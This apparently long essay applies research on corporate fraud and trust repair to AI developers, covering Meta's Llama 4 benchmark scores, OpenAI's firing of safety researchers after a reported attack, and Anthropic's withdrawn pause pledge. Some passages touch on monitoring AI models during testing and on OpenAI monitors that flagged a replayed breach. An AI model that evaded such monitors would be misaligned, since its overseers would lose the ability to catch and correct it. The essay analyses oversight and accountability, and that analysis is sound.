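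Three years later, the fraud companies had about as many outside directors as the control group, and their audit committees met more often. But no more analysts followed them than before, and institutions such as pension funds held no more of their shares. Farber concludes that the companies still had a credibility problem. However, companies that improved their governance outperformed on the stock market, even after Farber adjusted for their profits.

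The results are consistent if the measures capture different things. An investor who doubts a company's next set of accounts may still pay more for the company because better directors will run the business better or make another expensive scandal less likely. Analysts and institutions may also stay away from a company for reasons unrelated to its honesty, such as its having become too small to be worth their attention. Farber's evidence that the boards recovered is therefore stronger than the evidence that trust recovered.

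Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues (2006) were more optimistic in *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud*, a study of American companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001. These companies also increased the share of outsiders on their boards and on the committees that monitor management. Their long-run share-price and operating performance was comparable to that of similar companies that had not been accused. The researchers take this as a sign that better internal control helps to restore confidence.

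However, comparable performance after an accusation does not undo the initial loss. If an accusation lowers one of two $100 shares to $80 and both then rise by 10% a year, they perform equally well from that point, but after three years one is worth $106 and the other $133. The sample also covers frauds against the government and other parties, so some of these companies may never have published a false account.

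### Whether reform caused the recovery

Companies that are able to recover may also be the ones able to reform, because a sound business helps them attract respected directors and pay for better controls. A company close to bankruptcy may be unable to do either.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 companies are caught in fraud, 50 of them sound and 50 failing, and 80% of the sound ones reform their boards but 20% of the failing ones do. Suppose also that 70% of sound companies and 10% of failing ones recover whether or not they reform. Of the 50 companies that reformed, 29 will recover (58%). Of the 50 that did not, 11 will (22%). Reform will appear to more than double the chance of recovery, even though it had no effect.

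Researchers can adjust for profits, as Farber did, but investors know things about a company's prospects that can't be learned from last year's profits. Counting board members after three years also leaves out companies that have collapsed by then.

A legal requirement avoids much of this problem, because the company doesn't choose whether to reform. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress and the stock exchanges required more independent boards and audit committees. They also banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audited. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2016) compared companies that had to change with companies that already met the new rules. Both groups faced the same economy and public anger about fraud, so a larger fall in fraud among the companies forced to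 change is evidence that the rules caused it.

Requiring boards to be more independent significantly reduced the rate of fraud. Requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect, perhaps because many committees were already mostly independent. The ban on other services did not reduce fraud.

This is the best evidence here that structure changes conduct, though it is weaker than an experiment. Companies that had resisted independent directors may have differed in other ways, and other parts of the same reforms may have affected them more. Researchers can also count only detected frauds.

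Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 restating companies with 159 similar ones and found no relationship between the independence of the board and audit committee and the chance of a restatement. Restatements can result from honest errors, though, which independent directors can do little to prevent. Companies whose independent directors included someone with a background in accounting or finance did restate less often, so directors may need financial expertise as well as independence.

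### Goodwill after false accounts

Companies trying to repair their reputations do much more than change their boards. In *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014) found 1,765 reputation-building actions in the press releases of 94 restating companies, before and after their restatements, and of matched companies over the same periods. The restating companies took such actions more often after their restatements than before, and more often than the matched companies did. Their share prices also responded more favourably to these actions.

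According to *Ed deHaan* (Andrews, 2014), 94 companies that had intentionally misreported announced 898 actions in the year after their restatements. Of these, 51% benefited local communities (216), customers (189) or employees (54). The companies directed the rest at investors and lenders, for example by replacing executives, tightening internal controls or changing incentive pay.

The announcements raised share prices by an average of 2%, adjusted for general market movements. Andrews compares this with earlier research that put the reputational cost of an accounting scandal at about 27% of the share price. A share that has lost 27% must rise by 37% to return to its old price. The companies made between nine and ten announcements each, so even if every announcement had added a lasting 2%, share prices would have risen by only 21%.

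Investors also reacted more strongly to later profit announcements from the companies that had taken the most actions. Researchers measure this with the earnings response coefficient, which is the percentage change in the share price divided by the surprise in profits as a percentage of the share price. If a surprise worth 1% of the share price moves the price by 3%, the coefficient is 3. If investors doubt the accounts, the same surprise may move the price by only 1%. *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings* found no such drop in the coefficient for companies that changed the governance of their financial reporting after a restatement.

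The coefficient is a closer measure of trust than the share price because it shows whether investors act on what the company tells them. But Chakravarthy and colleagues found that it improved after actions aimed at other groups as well as at investors. Repairing internal controls gives investors a reason to believe a company's accounts, whereas donating to a local charity doesn't make those accounts more accurate.

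DeHaan's explanation is that customers, employees and neighbours also worry about a company that has cheated its investors, and may leave. An investor who sees the company winning them back has reason to expect higher profits. That would explain a higher share price, but it would less easily explain why investors believed the accounts more. Another possibility is that companies confident in their accounts felt able to spend more on those groups.

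Critics can judge a developer's response by asking whether a dishonest company could have done the same thing just as easily. A costly signal is an act that is much harder for an untrustworthy party than for a trustworthy one. Giving outsiders the records of every test run is a costly signal, because only a company that has hidden bad results has much to fear from them. A donation is not, since a million dollars costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one. A developer that answers a false safety claim by funding university scholarships may do some good, but it has given nobody a reason to believe its next claim.

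### Replacing the chief executive

*How firms respond to financial restatement* (Gomulya and Boeker, 2014) compared 352 restating companies with 352 similar ones. Within two years, 110 of the restating companies replaced their chief executives, compared with 56 of the others. These figures exclude chief executives who retired, left for health reasons or moved to another post.

The researchers found that companies with worse restatements more often hired someone who had already been a chief executive, had turned a company around or had attended an elite university. These companies less often hired someone with a background in finance or accounting, although their problem was their accounts and the researchers had expected the opposite.

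After a severe restatement, hiring a successor with an elite education brought a better share-price reaction, more positive news coverage and less negative coverage, though analysts slightly lowered their profit forecasts. Gomulya and Boeker point out that an elite education may be among the least informative signs of whether someone can fix the problem, yet it had the strongest effect across the widest range of audiences. The samples were small, with 36 successors for the share-price result and about as many for the forecast result.

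An AI developer could exploit this by hiring a famous scientist to run the division that published a false score. Newspapers would probably approve, but the accuracy of the next score would depend on what the scientist changes, and we can infer little about that from the scientist's fame.

*Restructuring to Repair Legitimacy* (Wang, 2010) suggests that the right remedy depends on the offence. The paper examined how share prices responded when Chinese companies punished for financial fraud announced different kinds of restructuring. After embezzlement or stock market manipulation, investors responded best to the dismissal of the chief executive and the appointment of new monitors, such as a new chair of the board. After fraudulent reporting, they responded better to changes in the business itself, such as selling assets, restructuring debt or buying another company. None of these measures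 worked after other improper accounting.

Wang's explanation is that executives embezzle for their own benefit, whereas companies falsify results because they are under pressure to perform. Dismissing an embezzler therefore removes the motive, but the successor to an executive who inflated profits faces the same pressure. The share-price reactions can't prove this, since investors also like asset sales and acquisitions that raise profits, but the reasoning applies well to benchmark scores. If a developer inflated a score because its model had fallen behind, its next head of AI will be tempted too. Wang also found that investors valued new monitors more than dismissals.

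### Announcements, penance and repentance

Announcing a reform can raise trust before anyone has seen it carried out. In one experiment, 94 MBA students read a press release in which a company restated its accounts because of fraud by employees below the top level. Half the students learned that the managers' past profit forecasts had been accurate, and half that they had been inaccurate. Some also read that the managers had improved internal controls and hired a well-qualified ethics officer.

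The students trusted the managers with the poor record less when the company had not announced these measures, but trusted both groups of managers equally when it had. The announcement therefore did the most for the managers whom the students had the least reason to believe. The measures may well have deserved some credit, but the students had only the company's word for them and no evidence that they worked.

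Dirks, Kim, Ferrin and Cooper ran four experiments in the United States and Singapore that help to explain when such measures work. The University of Southern California summarised them in *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011). In two, participants played a game with a virtual partner who at some point kept all the money they had earned together. The other two used a story much like the one Ferrin and colleagues used, about a chief executive who broke his promise to share in a pay cut. The researchers tested substantive responses (punishment, regulation or new policies) rather than words alone.

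These responses restored trust to the extent that participants saw them as repentance, which meant that the offender regretted the act and had resolved to behave differently. In some cases, preventive rules and offers of money restored less trust than a convincing apology. Rules did help when they came with a believable apology, and they helped more after incompetence than after dishonesty.

Whether the offender acted voluntarily matters for the same reason. Kim gives the example of Anthony Weiner, an American congressman who resigned after a scandal over sexual messages. People could see that others had forced him out, so his resignation gave them no evidence that he felt regret. Resigning would have done more to restore trust in him if he had seemed to be punishing himself.

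The strongest evidence that governance reduces fraud comes from rules that companies had to follow, and complying with such rules is poor evidence that an AI developer is repentant. A voluntary reform looks more repentant, but the developer can design it to constrain very little and drop it later. Warranted trust depends on whether the developer's claims have become more reliable, not on whether it is repentant, so outsiders should give an imposed rule full credit if it works.

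A company's regret for misleading people is still some evidence of how it will behave. Rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and a company that regrets its conduct is more likely to behave well in situations the rules don't cover. A developer can show regret and bind itself at the same time by volunteering for a rule it can't easily withdraw, such as a multi-year contract that gives an outside evaluator the right to publish its findings.

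### Changes that would matter at an AI developer

Someone outside the launch team should sign off on every evaluation score the company publishes. The sign-off should record the exact model version, the test harness, the number of runs, and whether the score is the average or the best of those runs. Marketing could choose which approved scores to advertise, but it could not pick the run or change the number. Any later change to the page that reports the scores would need the same sign-off.

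OpenAI's central publication team would be a natural place for this kind of sign-off. Requiring someone to sign off on the model version would have stopped Meta from reporting the LMArena score of a model nobody could download, or at least shown who had approved it. The check will fail if the signer reports to the head of the launch, because the signer's career then depends on approving the claims.

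Suppose a manager gets a $100,000 bonus if a new model tops a public ranking at launch, and a false score has a 20% chance of being discovered within a year. If the company pays the bonus immediately and never asks for it back, a false score that secures first place is worth $100,000 to the manager. If the company holds the bonus for a year and cancels it when a score proves false, the false score is still worth $80,000 on average. Deferring pay is therefore a strong deterrent only when discovery is likely. The company can remove the reward altogether by not tying the bonus to the ranking.

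If staff lose their bonuses whenever the company corrects a score, they will avoid looking for errors. A developer should therefore let people keep their bonuses if they promptly report their own honest mistakes, and cancel the bonuses of those who knew a figure was false and left it in place.

Independent directors can help only if information reaches them and their decisions hold. The head of evaluation should be able to report to them without the chief executive present, and at least one director should know enough about testing to ask how a score was produced. Legal power isn't always enough. OpenAI's board used its authority to remove Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back as chief executive within days.

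Employees are often the first to know that a claim is false. They need a way to object in writing, a deadline for an answer and someone to appeal to who has no stake in the launch. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times for this account. If the account is accurate, the employees could reach executives but had no one who could put their warning ahead of the launch date.

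A developer can announce any of these changes in an afternoon. The evidence that they have changed its conduct takes longer to appear:

| Change | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Independent approval of scores | The developer delays an announcement, or publishes a lower score than the launch team wanted, and the approval record shows why |
| New pay rules | The published terms no longer reward rankings, and someone responsible for a false figure has lost money |
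| Stronger board | Directors have postponed or changed a launch, and the decision held |
| Protection for objectors | The developer publishes how many objections staff raised and what it did about them; people who objected still work there and still win promotion |

An approval process that has never rejected anything over many launches probably isn't much of a test. One year without a delayed launch proves little, because a company with perfect conduct might never have to delay one.

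### Meta's reorganisation after Llama 4

Meta responded to the disappointment over Llama 4 mainly by changing its staff and departments. In June 2025 it hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun's account that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved suggests that the episode contributed to the reorganisation, but Meta also wanted a stronger model and would have had reason to make these changes without any scandal.

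*Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported further upheaval in June 2026, with a unit of 6,500 people in open revolt after Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data. Meta's own chief technology officer called that reorganisation "atrocious". *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) argues that Meta's engineers had been free to balance business interests against sound engineering until around April 2026, and that its leaders then wrecked this culture. Orosz writes from the viewpoint of senior engineers and is plainly angry on their behalf.

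The 2026 changes were not a response to Llama 4, but an engineer who fears a transfer to data labelling has less reason to argue with a manager about a benchmark score. A company that reorganises for unrelated reasons can therefore still weaken its protection against false claims.

Distrusting everyone involved in a misleading score is also a poor form of punishment. If one person chose the flattering model versions and another objected, both lost their standing. The next person who notices a misleading score will learn that objecting causes trouble and earns no credit later.

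A new head of AI could be the start of real reform at Meta. To show this, Meta would have to publish what it found out about Llama 4, including who approved the comparison and whether anyone objected. It would also have to name the post that now approves scores and show that whoever holds it doesn't report to the head of the launch. The best evidence would be a series of launches in which every score comes from the model customers can get, even on benchmarks where a special version would have done better. Outsiders could check much of this for any model whose weights Meta publishes.

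### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

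OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

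The researchers dispute this. Balesni called the dismissals pretextual. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, and in their own posts, give these accounts:

- Korbak was told by phone or in person, with nothing in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody specified what he had said or when. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
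- Balesni heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter adds that board members and senior executives knew about this work.
- Jasmine Wang heard that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The letter describes her opening a sensitive message by accident and reporting this to the executive within minutes.

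Twenty House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Many people use this setting for ordinary privacy, but a company can fairly object if staff use it to discuss an incident under investigation, because it destroys evidence.

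Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly against them because their outside contacts had become inconvenient. But OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe policies that were changing as they worked. The text of each rule, with the date staff received it, would help considerably to show who is right. In Jasmine Wang's case, the IT requests and the email log should show whether she asked for her access to be removed and how quickly she reported the message.

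OpenAI can't simply publish personnel files, since former employees have a right to privacy and the case may end in court. It could let an independent reviewer read them and publish a conclusion, ideally with the researchers' consent. Without such a review, the company has made the accusations, investigated them and ruled on them itself. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as proof that self-policing is risky. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and isn't neutral, but the objection holds even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers.

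The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who was right either. In the earlier example, 20 employees knew that a denial was false, and the chance that at least one would tell an outsider within a year was 64%. If the dismissals frighten them enough to halve each person's chance of talking, that figure drops to 40%, and the false denial would more likely than not go unexposed that year. Staff who can't tell which contacts are allowed may avoid all of them, including those their jobs require.

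OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, so they are a fair test of whether it follows through. Korbak and colleagues asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Writing a rule that names the permitted contacts, the information staff may share and the person who can approve exceptions would take the company little effort. They also asked it to keep its promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. By November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as apparently much more restrictive than OpenAI had promised.

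To show that the dismissals enforced a rule and did not punish dissent, OpenAI would have to prove that the rule existed before the three acted, that they knew about it and that colleagues who did the same thing faced the same consequences. It would also have to explain what happened to the earlier warnings about monitoring. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August reply to a previous congressional letter did not mention those warnings.

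OpenAI has made at least one technical change that bears on those warnings. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face attack. This is better evidence than a new committee would be, because it tests the safeguard itself. But OpenAI already knew every step of the attack when it built the monitors. A stronger test would use attacks that outsiders design and keep secret until the monitors have run, and an employee would be free to report any attack the monitors missed.

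## Withdrawing or weakening a safety commitment

A developer can correct a wrong benchmark score by publishing the right one, but no similar correction exists when it no longer wants to keep a safety promise. People may have joined the company, or decided that it needed less regulation, because of that promise, and a new policy document doesn't undo their decisions. How far they should trust the developer's next promise depends on how it withdrew or weakened the last one.

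### Four ways out of a promise

Retreats from safety commitments differ in ways that matter for judging honesty, but critics tend to call them all broken commitments and companies tend to call them all policy updates.

| What the developer does | What an outsider can infer about its honesty |
|---|---|
| Breaks the promise in secret | It deceives people for as long as the promise stays on its website. If those responsible knew, this is as bad as a false score. |
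| Changes the promise just before it would bind | Little for certain. The developer may have learned something, or may never have meant to bear the cost. |
| Withdraws the promise openly and well in advance | It is being honest about its present plans. It may still have misled people when it made the promise. |
| Uses a revision clause that was always there | Nothing bad, if the clause's conditions are met and the developer had made the clause as easy to notice as the promise. |

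The timing of a change to a safety commitment is evidence of the developer's motives, because a developer acting in bad faith has a reason to wait. Until the commitment takes effect, it earns goodwill and requires little. Suppose a commitment takes effect in two years, and a developer that has honestly changed its mind is equally likely to say so in any of the 24 months, which gives it about a 4% chance of doing so in the last month. If a developer acting in bad faith has a 50% chance of waiting until then, a last-month change multiplies the odds of bad faith by 12. But honest developers also learn most about what a commitment will require shortly before it takes effect. If a quarter of honest changes come in the last month, the factor is only 2.

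Anthropic made a late change of this kind in May 2025. Its framework required ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. On 14 May, the company changed the framework so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft of a model's weights by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

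In the changelog, Anthropic explained that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, gave another reason in 2026. Some people had believed that ASL-3 would stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but readers of the changelog would not have learned that Anthropic might have been unable to provide the protection.

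### How trust recovers with and without a lie

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured how much a lie adds to the damage that bad conduct does to trust. In the study, 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game for money. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The researchers measured trust by whether participants passed the money.

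The partner was fictional and treated every participant the same way, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned the partner's decision even in rounds when they kept their money.

The eight groups, of 30 to 39 people each, differed only in the partner's messages. Half the participants received a false promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds. Before the third round, the partner sent no message, a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, or both. The table gives the share who passed the money, calculated from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report. The long-run figures are projections from their statistical model.

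| Message before round 3 | No earlier lies, rounds 3–6 | No earlier lies, long run | Earlier lies, rounds 3–6 | Earlier lies, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 89% | 36% | 52% |
| Promise | 86% | 90% | 47% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 86% | 50% | 73% |

When the partner had taken the money without lying, fair conduct was enough to restore trust. The share of participants who passed money was trending toward 89%, even if the partner sent no message. When the partner had lied, the same conduct led to a share of only 52%.

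A promise sped up the recovery of trust but did not raise the level it eventually reached. In the third round, the promise increased passing by 58 percentage points among people who had not been lied to, but by only about 7 points among those who had. In the long run, people who had not been lied to had seen enough fair rounds that the promise no longer affected whether they passed. But they rated their partner's trustworthiness higher after a kept promise (4.77 out of 7) than without one (3.48). The apology had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because it offered no explanation or compensation and did not mention the lies.

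The lies worked at first, with 67% of those who received them passing their money in the first two rounds, compared with 46% of the others. A safety promise that a developer doesn't mean to keep can also bring early gains, by attracting staff and goodwill before anyone can test it.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but their data don't support so strong a claim. They tracked the recovery for only a few rounds, and the projected gap of 37 points has a standard error of 17, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 70 points. The game also made recovery easier than it usually is, because participants kept seeing their partner's good conduct after they had stopped trusting that partner. A researcher who refuses to work for a developer may never see how it behaves later.

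No participant had a partner who withdrew a promise before the money changed hands, so the experiment can't directly show how much an open withdrawal damages trust. It does suggest that a developer's chances of rebuilding trust depend on whether people think it only disappointed them or also deceived them. Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about which it did.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

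Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the pledge to pause. If a new model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

The escape clause was in a footnote near the end. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version, of October 2024.

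In February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew the pledge under its general right to amend the policy, rather than using the footnote. An amendment required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. A reader of the footnote in 2025 could have expected Anthropic to lower its safeguards after a rival's misconduct, but not to drop the pledge beforehand.

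Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The main changes were these:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Anthropic pauses if the required protections are not ready | Anthropic delays only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all rivals with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
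| **Protection against theft by states** | Required once models can dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended to the industry |
| **Safety targets** | Required safeguards for each capability threshold | A roadmap of public goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |
| **Reports on risk** | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports when a model is released | An overall risk report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risks |
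| **Outside review** | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus a review of the risk report if a model is extremely capable and the public version is heavily redacted |

GovAI points out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. However, Anthropic used to promise strong future protections by default and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. Now it promises weaker ones by default and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

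Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments". The risk reports come closer to replacing what the company gave up. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must say so and describe what it did to seek regulation, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, strengthening some parts and weakening others. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it had given the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It had also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its specific commitments don't cover. But it reduced employees' access to unredacted risk reports. In February, the policy called for all staff with ordinary clearance to see these reports, so that they could object if the public version hid too much.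 Since July, it has required Anthropic to show them to only 200 employees, while the rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic announced this change, explaining that it needed to protect very sensitive information as the company grows.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the tests were ambiguous, whereas the company had expected its models to cross clear danger lines and thereby persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the protections that the most capable models would need.

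Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining those future protections loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which counts in its favour because few outsiders would have noticed the loose definition.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the change mainly as a correction of design flaws. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, did not attribute it to a loss of hope for regulation, which he thought had happened earlier. He believed that both accounts were honest and that people remembered the policy's original purpose differently.

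The difference affects whether Anthropic might restore the pledge. If politics was the obstacle, the company could do so once governments became more willing to act. Karnofsky's objection would remain even then, because he doubts that anyone can specify in advance when it would be wise for one company to pause alone.

### Where critics and defenders disagree

Despite the anger, both sides agree on a good deal. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, knew of essentially nobody who wanted Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it had promised to. He also thanked the company for announcing the change in advance. The two sides disagree mostly about what Anthropic owed people for having made the promise.

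Critics first claim that Anthropic promised to pause. The text of the commitment supports them, though the footnote and the right to amend qualify the promise. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

They also claim that staff described the promise as binding. Habryka recalled that Anthropic employees had told him this more than a dozen times, often when he asked about another supposed promise, that the company would not advance AI capabilities. Most of these conversations were private, so he quoted a public one. In it, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

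Hubinger defended himself in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that the policy did state its conditions clearly, as he had claimed, and that he had not said Anthropic would never change them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the conditions whenever it likes.

Hubinger used "commitment" to mean a clear rule currently in force, while Habryka meant a rule that the company would keep even when doing so required sacrifices, which is what most people mean by a promise. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, agreed that the Hubinger quotation was a poor example but accepted the broader charge. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many employees had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and he counted himself among those who had shown poor judgement. Habryka credited Karnofsky, by contrast, with having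 been consistent throughout.

People disagree about how much others relied on the promise. One commenter wrote that many people had made career decisions because of it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom. Thomas said that the policy had definitely played some role in recruitment, but that the idea that Anthropic would not push the frontier had mattered more. He disputed that the policy had weakened regulation, saying that its purpose had been to show lawmakers that such rules could work.

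The evidence that people relied on the pledge is therefore believable but thin. Anthropic could improve it by anonymously surveying its staff on whether the pledge influenced their decision to join. If only a few say yes, the critics have exaggerated the harm, but if many do, Anthropic will know that it owes its staff an explanation.

#### Whether rigid promises were a mistake

Karnofsky's argument against rigid promises draws on what he saw inside Anthropic. He credits the old policy with one partial success, in which Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The goal was ambitious but achievable, and he believes Anthropic would not have made this progress without something like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities.

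The next goals would have required protection against state-backed thieves within perhaps two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it short of pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Teams lost the urgency they had felt before. He also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because any other finding would have triggered a pause. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

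This is his best argument, because it concerns the reliability of what the company tells the public. If a developer must stop work whenever its own test finds a danger, it has a strong motive not to find one. Dropping the requirement to stop is one remedy, but the developer could also let someone else run the test.

Habryka replies that the mistake was foreseeable. He says he told Anthropic staff for years that they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers and would end up changing the requirement, but they dismissed this, and some told him to defer to the company's security experts. If his account is right, Anthropic was warned early that its promise was unrealistic, which weakens the defence that it simply learned from experience.

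Karnofsky complained that people treated any loosening of Anthropic's policy as dishonourable, which made the policy hard to fix. Mowshowitz saw that reaction as the way the policy was enforced. Nobody could sue Anthropic for failing to pause, so the prospect of public anger was most of what held the company to its promise. Karnofsky does want the company to face some resistance when it revises its policy, but less than it faced this time. They disagree about how much, and a developer that profits from loosening its own rules is badly placed to decide.

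#### Whether the notice came early enough

Karnofsky argued that waiting to change the pledge until it was about to bind would have taught other developers to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. GovAI reached a similar view by comparing Anthropic's options. The company could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the escape clause, or drop it with an explanation and add other measures. GovAI preferred the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added.

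Anthropic announced the change before the pledge might have bound it, but months after debate began inside the company. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Thomas recalled that many staff could see early discussion of something like it in January 2025, and could see drafts close to the final version for at least three months before publication. In May 2025, after these discussions had begun, Anthropic published version 2.2, which repeated in its opening lines that the company had made a public commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards.

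The May sentence was probably not a lie, because the change was still only a proposal, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the new policy only very recently. But someone who joined Anthropic that summer because of the pledge would not have known that the company was reconsidering whether to pause alone, which many of their new colleagues knew. The company could have added a line saying so.

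On this evidence, Karnofsky has the better argument about whether to keep the promise, but his critics are right about how Anthropic had let people understand it. The February 2026 announcement was honest. The earlier conduct was closer to recklessness than to lying, because staff encouraged people to rely on a promise whose strength nobody had defined and the company, as GovAI notes, failed to correct the impression. Those who were misled have good reason to discount Anthropic's next promise, though not necessarily its statements of fact.

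### Retreats at other developers

OpenAI loosened its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. OpenAI announced this exception before needing it, and more prominently than Anthropic had in its footnote.

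Google was less direct. Since 2018, its *AI Principles* had listed applications it would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it published new principles without the list. In the accompanying post, two senior executives mentioned global competition for leadership in AI but did not highlight the removal, so readers had to compare the two versions to find out.

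Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the framework in August. The delay was a small failure, but anyone could see it because the promise had a date.

A safety commitment that lapses when any competitor misbehaves protects the public about as well as the least careful competitor does. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Suppose that all 12 would lower their safeguards once any one of them released a dangerous model without protection, and that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does, freeing the rest to lower their safeguards, is 46%. Real exceptions are narrower than this, and laws in some places now hold developers to the frameworks they publish, but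 these limits don't eliminate the risk.

### Whether a costly delay repairs the loss

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would find a reason to go ahead however risky its models became. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period when doing so significantly hurt its interests.

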